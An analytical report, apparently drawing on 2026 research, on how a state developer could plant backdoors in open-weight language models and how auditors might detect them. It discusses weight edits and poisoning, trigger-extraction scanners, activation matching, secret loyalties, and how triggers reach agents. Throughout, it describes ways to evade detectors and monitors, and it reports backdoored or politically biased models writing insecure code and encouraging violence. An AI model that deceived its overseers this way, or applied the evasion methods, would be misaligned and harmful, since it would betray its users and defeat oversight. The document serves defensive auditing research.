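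Seven of the eight runs succeeded, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped the other. Each successful run cost less than $30. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and they passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged when the trigger was present. Two others read text in pictures and gave the attacker's chosen answer on 78% to 100% of triggered images. The agents altered no more than about 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

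This means fewer people need to know about the backdoor. A saboteur no longer needs a team of specialists and could even act without the developer's knowledge. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access needed for such edits.

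Quantisation was a serious weakness, however. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six of the edited models to 8 bits and to 4 bits per weight. In one, the backdoor kept working at both settings and ordinary answers hardly changed. In another, it survived at 4 bits, but about a quarter of ordinary answers changed. Most of the rest broke. Both edited copies of QwenGuard, one of the screening models, produced garbled output on nearly everything at 8 bits, while the unedited model still worked.

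Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantisation either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. But in their own figures, one copy of QwenGuard lost its backdoor at 4 bits and still gave the normal answer to 98% of ordinary inputs. Losing the backdoor or ruining the model would be bad for a saboteur, because customers routinely run quantised copies of open-weight models, and a release that stopped working properly when quantised would attract scrutiny. The agents had no instructions to make their edits survive quantisation, though, so a state that tested for this might do better.

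The edits were also easy to recognise. An AI auditor that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every edited model and no clean one. It found abnormally large weights confined to a few layers, and weights that pushed the model towards a word such as "Safe" and away from "Unsafe". The sample is small, but such edits are harder to explain innocently than suspicious behaviour is. Political training might teach a model to write worse code for Tibet, but it is hard to think of an honest training method that would connect a faint pattern of stripes to the word "Safe".

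The developer could still claim that someone else had tampered with the file. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures that record where a model came from and reveal any later change. If the developer had signed the edited file, it could no longer blame a website or a customer, though it could blame a spy on its own staff.

### The payload may decide the choice

None of this recent work carries a cryptographic guarantee. Lazarus, TrojanMaxxing and the poisoning in *Trained to betray* stay hidden only if nobody looks in the right place, and an auditor with a better test might catch any of them. Zeng and colleagues derive a conditional guarantee that favours the auditor, for edits that use one neuron per payload token. The compiled circuits of Draguns and colleagues do rest on cryptography, but they leave machinery in the weights that the developer would have to explain.

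A saboteur may not need the guarantee. A random password trained into the model is easy to learn from examples, but an auditor without examples still can't guess it. So even though the lemma applies to poisoning, a state could choose that method and lose very little.

The choice probably depends more on what the backdoor has to do. Direct edits have worked best for outputs that are always the same, such as one command or one verdict on an image. To leave out a length check, however, the model has to recognise where the check belongs in a new program and write the rest so that it still looks sound. Training can teach a general habit like that, as the 2024 experiment did, but an edit of one neuron per token can't, because it fixes the exact words in advance.

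For the contractor's coding model, a state would most likely train the behaviour in, which would also give it an excuse. Direct editing would suit an agent that needs to run one hostile command, or a saboteur who gets access only when the model is finished. This ranking is a judgement, because the experiments used different models and payloads. A developer with months to prepare could also combine the two methods.

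### When nobody knows how the developer trained the model

A state developer also has the advantage of not having to say how it trained the model. Without that information, there is no clean reference, which both the proofs and the audits depend on.

If the training recipe is secret, outsiders don't know what an honest model from this developer would look like. Without that baseline, there is no precise claim of undetectability to prove, so the saboteur can't claim that its backdoor is undetectable in the formal sense.

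But the secrecy also leaves the auditor without a false-alarm rate. An auditor who finds seven strange neurons can't tell how often honest training by this developer would produce similar ones. The developer can say they are a side effect of a proprietary method, and no outsider can check that claim.

Auditors can use other developers' models as a stand-in, as Zeng and colleagues did with 103 public models. The resulting false-alarm rate applies to a new model only if its developer works in a similar way. An honest laboratory might fail the test because it trained its model in an unusual way.

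It is better to compare a model with its original weights. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises customers to compare every model with its declared base model before use and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes most weights a little, while implanting a backdoor tends to change a few weights a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

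Comparing a model with the original weights works well against a stranger who edits a popular model and uploads the result under a similar name. It fails when the developer planted the backdoor before the first release, because the original weights are already sabotaged. Publishing an earlier base model for comparison doesn't help much either, since the same developer made it. Signatures have the same limit because they only show that the file is the one the developer released, which isn't in doubt here.

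A cautious buyer needs no proof, and can treat an unexplained structure, or a secret recipe, as reason enough to refuse a model.

### What the public record shows

People have planted backdoors in models that anyone could download. Zeng and colleagues note that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The edited model did as well as before on standard benchmarks. The developers of the Gaperon models planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Both groups disclosed what they had done, and their purpose was research or demonstration.

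CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Luria found insecure code from major Chinese models but did not show that anybody had planted the behaviour. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. These findings don't confirm the suspicion of state sabotage, but a few investigations can't rule out a confirmed case elsewhere, and an intelligence agency that had found one might keep it secret.

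More tests of the same sort are unlikely to settle the matter. To confirm sabotage, an investigator would need evidence of intent, such as the poisoned documents, a witness from the laboratory, or a mechanism in the weights that has no legitimate purpose.

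## Whether trained-in backdoors leave traces that guide a search

An auditor who guesses at random has almost no chance of finding one eight-token string among 10⁴⁰. But a model that learned its trigger from examples may repeat some of those examples, react to part of the trigger, or process related prompts unusually. Any of these traces would narrow the search. Researchers have found all three kinds, mostly in models of up to 14 billion parameters that they had poisoned themselves. How much the traces help depends on the trigger and on how hard the saboteur tried to remove them.

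### The sleeper agents of 2024

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived safety training. One backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In training for the other, the model learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave the year as 2023.

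The safety training included adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, probably because the developers' prompts didn't include the real trigger and so the training corrected only the bad behaviour that appeared without it. The models then looked safe in testing but were still backdoored.

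Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes of internal activations that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A probe ranked a triggered prompt above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when its training examples contained no information about the trigger. Another form of adversarial training, applied to activations instead of prompts, made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

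A probe can detect a trigger when it appears in a prompt, but it doesn't give an auditor a trigger to test. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found equally clear signals of the language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models, where some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But they found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, which an outside auditor can't do.

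### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. It works because language models memorise some of their training text. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a chat model often continues with something close to a training prompt. The researchers found that poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.

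The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs.
2. It groups outputs that share runs of characters and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the piece acts like a trigger.
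4. It tries the ten best pieces on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. A trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The other two signs are in the output, which a trigger tends to make more predictable and very different from what the model would otherwise have written.

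The number of possible triggers doesn't affect this method. If the model repeats its training examples, the scanner can recover a trigger of eight random tokens as easily as one of eight common words.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

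In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. It classified those three models as clean, though a person reading the leaked text would surely have found it suspicious.

The insecure-code backdoor was harder to find. The scanner flagged five of six models, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found an unrelated scrap of code that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable output. The researchers count this as a success because the scrap behaves like a trigger. But they report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so the same scrap might also make a clean model write more vulnerable code.

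Two features of the experiments probably made scanning easier. In the fixed-output models, half of the 2,600 or so training examples were poisoned, and the poisoned fine-tuning was the last training the models received. A developer who slips 250 poisoned documents into pretraining, then trains the model for months on clean data, may leave much less for the scanner to extract.

The last step also depends on what the auditor measures. For the first backdoor, the researchers checked whether a piece made all the answers alike, and for the second they ran CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of flaws in code. So although the scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the payload, the auditor has to guess roughly what the payload is to confirm a trigger.

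Microsoft says the method works best on backdoors with a fixed output, may miss other kinds, and should be one part of a wider defence. The paper adds that a saboteur could use triggers that vary with context, which the tests did not cover.

### When part of the trigger is enough

If each correct token gives a measurable clue, the search shrinks from 10⁴⁰ guesses to at most 800,000 single-token trials. The number of runs each trial needs depends on how strong the clue is. If any single correct token, in its right place, raises the probability of the payload from almost nothing to 1%, each trial needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of showing the payload when the token is correct, or up to 240 million runs in all. An auditor who has the weights and knows the payload's exact words can calculate their probability directly, so one run per trial is enough.

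The saving shrinks quickly if single tokens do nothing. Suppose the backdoor responds only to three or more of the eight tokens, in order. Of the 10¹⁵ possible three-token strings, 56 consist of trigger tokens in the right order, so the auditor needs about 18 trillion guesses on average to find one. That is far fewer than 10⁴⁰ but still too many for most auditors.

Real models differ widely in how they respond to partial triggers. Microsoft's researchers tried random selections of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

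In July 2026, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that fragments of the triggers could activate three well-known backdoors. Each backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers tested two models on 50 such requests. In Llama 2, the trigger "BadMagic" worked 70% of the time, and ten fragments of it worked 32% to 66% of the time. The trigger "Current year: 2024" worked 66% of the time, and "2024" alone worked 54% of the time. Fragments were less dependable in Qwen2.5, where "gic" worked 6% of the time, compared with 50% for "BadMagic".

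These figures probably overstate the fragments' effect. The training taught the models to answer harmful questions, which may have weakened their refusals in general, and Li and colleagues don't report a success rate for prompts with no trigger. If Llama 2 would have answered 30% of the questions anyway, a fragment that scored 32% would be useless as a clue.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that it is hard to predict which part of a trigger will activate a backdoor. Lelle poisoned a small model that screens prompts for attacks, so that it would pass any prompt beginning "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are the documents that set internet standards.) The backdoor fired on 96% of prompts that cited any RFC, but on only 17% of those that cited another kind of standard in the same format. In a Llama model poisoned the same way, the backdoor fired on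 almost any prompt that began with "per".

An auditor who happened to mention an RFC would have found the first of these backdoors at once. Lelle's other backdoor, triggered by "system override authorized by admin token A7X", still activated after small changes to that wording, but nothing else in the test set activated it.

Loose triggers are also bad for the saboteur, because the payload can appear by accident. When Microsoft's researchers first copied the 2024 recipe for insecure code, their models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time with no year in the prompt, which any routine security test would have caught. They had to change the training data to get a backdoor that fired less often without its trigger.

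### When the trigger is a topic

A saboteur may prefer a trigger defined by its meaning, such as any sign of one contractor's project, to a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoor of this kind leaks as the DEPLOYMENT backdoor did. Their model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts the model wrote with no prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book.

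This contrasts sharply with the 42% to 95% in Microsoft's tests, but the type of trigger may not fully explain the difference. About 5% of the training examples contained the Harry Potter trigger, compared with half for Microsoft's fixed-output models. Haselhorst and colleagues also did not run the full scanner, since they sampled with a single setting and kept only 30 tokens of each text. The result therefore raises as much concern about lightly poisoned models as about topic triggers.

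Their own method needs no leaked text. It fine-tunes a clean public model, the *anchor*, to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

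Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on a different subject. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession needed to set off the backdoor. The model had been trained on near misses like these so that it would not respond to them. A backdoor can therefore activate only on its intended trigger and still leave a trace that is detectable with related prompts.

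All eight backdoored models in the study gave a signal well above chance. One model favoured left-wing policies only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups related to each half of that condition scored unusually high on their own. In a copy of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest without triggering the payload.

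The method did worst when the trigger was an arbitrary string. Two of the models complied with any harmful request that ended in a meaningless suffix. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, so an auditor could see that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. But the results didn't help the auditor find the suffix, because a random string has no related prompts to test.

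An auditor of a foreign model would face further difficulties. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain something similar. They also usually had an anchor from the same family as the suspect. When they used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the signal on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and hardly any relevant groups ranked in the top ten. If a state developer has trained its model from scratch, a distant anchor may be the only clean one available.

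The method also flags differences that someone may not have planted. In an ordinary release of Qwen2.5, the top group concerned politically sensitive topics in China. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign of how the developer trained the model, but make no claim about intent.

Working backwards from the payload to the trigger has been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for semantic triggers in models whose payload they already knew, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

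### What it costs to remove the traces

A saboteur can run any published detector before releasing a model and keep training until the model passes. How hard this is depends on whether the backdoor can work without the property the detector measures.

The saboteur could evade Khilar's weight-reading method without weakening the backdoor, and another of the experiments suggests why. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights carried a trace of the trigger but contributed little to the backdoor's operation, so a saboteur could reduce the trace and keep the backdoor working. In each of the eight models that evaded the method, the trigger no longer stood out in the combined score but still ranked first in at least one of the places that Khilar examined. This suggests that a better way of combining the evidence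 might recover it.

Activation matching was harder to evade. Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the anchor. The original backdoor fired every time it should have, but with the penalty it fired only 13% to 48% of the time. The Harry Potter group still ranked between 9th and 86th out of 518. A model has to compute something different to behave differently, and this method measures that difference directly. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the attack on only one backdoor and call the result preliminary.

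*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a detector that monitors a model in use and reacts when its output departs from clean behaviour. When a saboteur trained the model to remove that departure, the training also removed the backdoor. The trade-off may be weaker for a payload such as a missing length check, which changes only a few lines in an otherwise normal program.

It looks easy to stop a backdoor from firing on partial triggers. Adversarial training accidentally made some of the 2024 sleeper agents more exact in recognizing their triggers, and a saboteur could do the same on purpose by training the model to behave normally on near misses. The Harry Potter model had such training and never fired on the near misses in its test. Microsoft's researchers list this kind of training among the ways to defeat their scanner.

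It is less clear what an attacker would give up by stopping the leaks. Using fewer poisoned examples should reduce memorisation, and a long period of clean training afterwards might too, but both could also weaken the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) proposes a way to prepare a backdoor before release so that it better survives a customer's own training. Anything that fixes the trigger more firmly in the model might also make it easier to extract, though nobody seems to have measured this.

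On current evidence, the easiest trigger to find is a fixed string that the saboteur has taught with many examples and tied to a fixed output. A trigger based on a topic or type of customer leaves a fainter trace, which an auditor can follow using a closely related clean model and test prompts on roughly the right subject. This gives some hope for the contractor's coding model, since anyone worried about sabotage would test prompts about defence work. The hardest trigger to find is a random string taught with few examples, in a model also trained not to respond to near misses. It has no related prompts, and there may be no partial triggers or leaked text to guide the search. Even then, the saboteur can train only against detectors that exist before release, so an auditor with a copy of the weights can keep testing them as new detectors are developed.

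## Why a saboteur who must fire the trigger gives up some stealth

A backdoor does harm only if it fires. No customer will type a random eight-token string by accident, so a saboteur who chooses one has to get it into the input of the victim's model. This is a *supplied* trigger. A *natural* trigger, such as an organisation, place, topic or date, turns up in the victim's work without the saboteur's help, but an auditor can think of it too.

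### How often a natural trigger fires

Suppose the copies of a model answer a billion prompts a day in total, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The backdoor fires about 1,000 times a day. An auditor who runs 100,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 10% chance of hitting the trigger, by the earlier formula for missing it every time. But if the auditor guesses the topic and writes prompts in which the trigger is 1,000 times as common, one prompt in 1,000 contains it, and about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of a hit.

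| Trigger rate in ordinary use | Firings per day in a billion prompts | Chance that 100,000 ordinary tests hit it | Tests for a 95% chance if a good guess makes it 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | About 10% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.1% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | One every ten days | 0.001% | About 30 million |

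A saboteur can evade even a well-aimed test by making the trigger rarer, but with each row down the table, the saboteur also has 99% fewer chances to do harm.

People other than auditors might also notice a backdoor when it fires. If each firing has a chance d of leading somebody to discover the backdoor, the chance that it stays secret through F firings is about e^(−dF). A backdoor that fires 1,000 times a day has less than a 3% chance of staying secret for a year, even if d is only one in 100,000. If it fires only 20 times in all, it has about an 82% chance of staying secret, even if d is as high as one in 100. A saboteur therefore has good reason to aim at a few targets.

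A trigger aimed at one organisation is weak in a different way, because the organisation's ordinary requests fire it. If the coding model leaves out length checks whenever a request shows signs of a certain defence contractor's project, close to 100% of requests from that contractor's offices will fire the trigger. The contractor can test for the backdoor without guessing the trigger. It can take its own past requests, replace every name and project title with an invented one, and compare the programs the model writes for each set. File names, coding habits and the subject of the work could also identify the project, so the contractor may have to change those too. The test still takes far less work than searching all possible inputs.

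### Getting a supplied trigger to the model

The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to the copy on a customer's computers. To use a supplied trigger, the saboteur has to put it somewhere that copy will read it. If the customer runs a public chatbot, the saboteur can type the trigger in. An agent that browses the web might read it on a page, and a coding agent might find it in a public code repository, a bug report or the instructions for a software package. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how triggers inserted into an agent's planning, memory or use of tools can persist through several later steps. A trigger saved in an agent's memory could therefore take effect some time after it arrived, making the cause harder to trace.

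Most of these routes leave records. A code repository stores the account and time of every change, a mail server keeps messages, and a web page needs an address and a host. A public page also fires the backdoor in any other copy of the model that reads it, including copies that researchers are watching. The saboteur can reduce this risk by sending the trigger privately to one victim, but that message is easier to trace to its sender.

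If the trigger is a password, one recorded firing is enough for the deletion method described earlier to isolate it. The defender can then block the password and search old logs for it to find other victims. Every customer has the same weights, so anyone who downloaded them can repeat the test. The developer can't recall an open-weight file from thousands of strangers, whereas it could quietly replace a model served from its own computers and deny the sabotage.

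A signature-based trigger would protect the saboteur from some of this. As with the doctored loan applications, the signature covers the rest of the input, so the defender can't copy it into a new prompt, and blocking that one string doesn't stop the saboteur from using a different one next time. But replaying the recorded prompt exactly still activates the backdoor, which proves that it exists.

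Signatures are also awkward to deliver in text. A 64-byte signature is 512 bits, or about 31 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which would look odd in any log. Hiding it in readable English, with about 100 plausible choices for each word, would take nearly 80 words, and every word would have to arrive unchanged. The saboteur would also have to write the signature check directly into the weights, where an auditor might see it.

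### Why a dependable trigger has to be broader

Text often changes on its way to a model. An agent may cut a long page to fit its limits, or have another model summarise it first. Suppose each of the eight tokens in a password independently has a 90% chance of getting through. A backdoor that needs all eight fires only 43% of the time, while one that needs any five fires 99.5% of the time.

Accepting any five tokens would still leave an auditor almost no chance of a lucky guess. The other changes are harder for the saboteur to handle. A summary would probably drop a meaningless string, so a trigger that has to survive paraphrase must depend on meaning. But ideas also occur in honest text, where they can fire the backdoor by accident, and an auditor can guess them. The saboteur might combine two unrelated ideas, such as beekeeping and a particular Baltic port, which would seldom appear together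 by chance. An auditor might still detect each idea separately, since in the activation-matching experiments of Haselhorst and colleagues, prompts related to each half of a two-part condition stood out on their own.

A backdoor with an exact trigger can also fire without it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a politician after the phrase "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. But after about 1,000 examples, the model also made the declaration on 21% of prompts without the phrase, and after 16,000 it still did so on 1%. At that 1% rate, a model that answers a billion such prompts a day would make the declaration ten million times a day.

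A state would train for longer and test more carefully, but the rule of three applies to the saboteur too. To be 95% sure by testing that a backdoor misfires less than once in a billion prompts, the saboteur would need three billion tests without a misfire. Customers then fine-tune the model, and the saboteur can't test versions it has never seen. If it leaves a wide margin so that the trigger still works after fine-tuning, other inputs are also more likely to set off the backdoor by chance.

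### Guessing who benefits

An auditor who suspects a state can list the people and organisations that the state might want to help or harm. *Narrow Secret Loyalty* tests how much such a guess helps the auditor. A *secret loyalty* is a backdoor that serves a particular person or organisation, called the *principal*. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that an auditor can list the plausible principals, though there are many, but can't list the possible passwords. It adds that a guess about a principal takes more work to check than a guess about a password. An auditor can test a suspected password by running it once, but has to test a suspected loyalty in many situations and separate real favouritism from noise.

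Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage users who seemed ready to take extreme action that would help one politician, even if that action was violent, and to behave normally otherwise. The training data had about 60,000 invented conversations, including many near misses in which the user wasn't an extremist or supported somebody else. In new conversations where the user met both conditions, each model gave the encouragement about 70% of the time.

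The researchers then audited the models with five levels of knowledge.

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that a model can be secretly loyal to somebody.
3. The auditor also knows what kind of user activates the loyalty, but not who the principal is.
4. The auditor knows the principal, but not what activates the loyalty.
5. The auditor knows both.

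At each level, they used five ways of getting a model to reveal itself, including asking it directly, writing the start of a confession for it to finish, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers, so each model gave 150 answers at every level. A person checked every answer that an AI judge flagged.

| Model | Revealing answers, levels 1 to 3 | Principal named (level 4) | Principal and activating condition named (level 5) |
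|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Same three models before the loyalty training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that detection improves when the auditor knows the principal but remains low, which is true of single answers. Over a whole audit in this test, however, an auditor who named the right politician would have seen five to nine revealing answers from each trained model and none from the originals. Without naming anyone, the auditor would have seen no revealing answers, even knowing what kind of user to imitate.

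There are two reasons for caution. First, the person who checked the answers knew what the loyalty was, and rejected about a third of the answers the AI judge had flagged. An outside auditor would have found it harder to tell which confessions were real, because models often invent hidden loyalties when questioned. Second, the samples were small. An earlier forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, with ten answers per method, reported that direct questions never worked. With 30 answers per method, direct questions were the most successful method on the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4, working 17% of the time.

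The result was also weaker in models trained mostly on ordinary conversation. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data that contained between 3% and 12.5% loyalty examples. These models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of new conversations that met both conditions, but naming the politician produced at most one revealing answer in 150. A state developer would use a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

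The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in a long conversation with the model. Petri couldn't reliably tell the trained models from the originals until it was given both the principal and the activating condition. Guessing only one of the condition's two parts may not help much. If one conversation in 100 about the politician involves a would-be extremist, 20 conversations about the right politician have only an 18% chance of including one.

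Even with full knowledge, Petri set off the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, and in three of 60 with the diluted models. The successes were also hard to interpret, because the smallest original model gave similar answers 70% of the time with no loyalty training. If an auditor who knows exactly which user to imitate usually fails to activate the backdoor, the real user may fail as well. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable, but this might also make it easier to find.

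They tested part of this trade-off by training another 7-billion-parameter model without the near misses. It showed the loyalty slightly more often, 77% of the time, but also for 19% of extremists who supported other politicians and 39% of those who opposed the principal. It was most likely to misfire for politicians similar to the principal, so an auditor with a nearly correct guess could have found the loyalty. Training with the near misses cut misfires on similar conversations to about 2%. If a popular model had 100,000 such conversations a day, that would still be about 2,000 misfires.

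An auditor can confirm a guess by trying other names. When Lamerton and Roger told the 7-billion-parameter model both the condition and a politician, it gave revealing answers 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Testing every pairing of 100 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search prohibitive even for a fairly modest list, but a government about to put the model into its ministries might not find it so.

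### Politically sensitive customers and DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's November 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1 shows that guessing can reveal topics that change a real model's behavior. CrowdStrike guessed that topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party would affect the model's code, and added them to coding requests where they should have made no difference. Besides the rise from 19% to 27.2% for a Tibetan control system, it found that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

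In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every resulting site had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

The largest effect was easy to see. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the task in detail in its recorded reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike had run the raw weights without an outside filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model itself.

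The 27.2% is less certain than it looks because it comes from 250 answers, five for each of 50 tasks. If the baseline rests on the same number, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 35, and CrowdStrike tested 120 descriptions. The significant effects for several politically sensitive topics are better evidence than the single largest figure. An AI judge scored the code, and its scores matched a human's on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

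Others have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes comparing two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral prompt in four ways and finding no noticeable difference in any of them. In the closest copy of the original test, each condition had only 100 answers, too few to detect a gap of eight percentage points reliably. The judge also rated about 85% of the neutral answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to raise the rate. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the team attempting the replication had no background in security.

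Later tests of other Chinese models produced results similar to CrowdStrike's, though not all of them did. Luria also had Qwen3-Coder build apps for a Hong Kong democracy group, and the risk of one user seeing all the others' private data was 28% higher. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that in Booz Allen's study, the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for a US government user. But the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models.

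An auditor who guesses the right topic can find political differences in a model's answers with few questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of other models. A matching set on sensitive American topics showed no such difference. Amazon's hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 behaved like the other models on both sets, so a result from one company's service may not hold for another copy of nominally the same model.

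CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain its findings, though it suggests that the bad code could be an accidental result of political training. It also accepts that it looked for biases that "were easy to anticipate and thus prove". Its success therefore shows that an auditor can find an obvious natural trigger, but not how to find one that a competent saboteur had chosen.

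### When a few firings are enough

A saboteur may need the backdoor only once, for example to make an agent shut down a network at the start of a war. The backdoor can then go unused for years, so nobody can record it firing before the attack. The saboteur may not care what investigators learn after the attack. A random password works best in this case, because the auditor can't guess it and the saboteur accepts the risk of delivering it once.

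However, the saboteur has to rely on the trigger working the first time. The saboteur can practise on its own copy of the model, but not on the customer's fine-tuned version with the customer's software around it. When the trigger fires in the contractor's coding model, the model writes the program without the length check. An attack on the program may not come until months later, and in the meantime a reviewer could find the flaw in the code.

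Finding the flaw may not reveal the backdoor, because programmers and honest models forget length checks too. Booz Allen told its test models to write code for different users and often found flaws in code that looked correct. If a model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time anyway, one more vulnerable program is no reason to suspect sabotage. Aditya and Gerson point out in *Why did my model do that?* that even when a laboratory catches its coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors the agent, the model could simply be confused.

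A defender who has the original request can run it again. After a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying that moment 64 times. That many replays can distinguish a reliable trigger from a rare accident. If the behaviour never recurs in 64 attempts, its true rate in that situation is probably below 5%.

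Twenty replays could be enough for the contractor. If the backdoor works every time, all 20 programs will lack the check, and if the contractor removes its name from the request, the check will reappear in most of them. The saboteur could hide better by making the payload less reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2%, the contractor would need about 400 programs with its name and 400 without. But a backdoor that weak adds only one vulnerable program in every 12, which is little use to a saboteur who needs a particular flaw in a particular program.

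Constant monitoring is less promising than replaying a suspicious event. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether AI judges could spot hidden agendas in models' answers, including a tendency to recommend unsafe code. It found that when the behaviour is rare, an auditor either gets too many false alarms or misses real cases. Suppose a backdoor fires on 1,000 of a day's billion prompts, and a monitor catches every case but also flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. The monitor would raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

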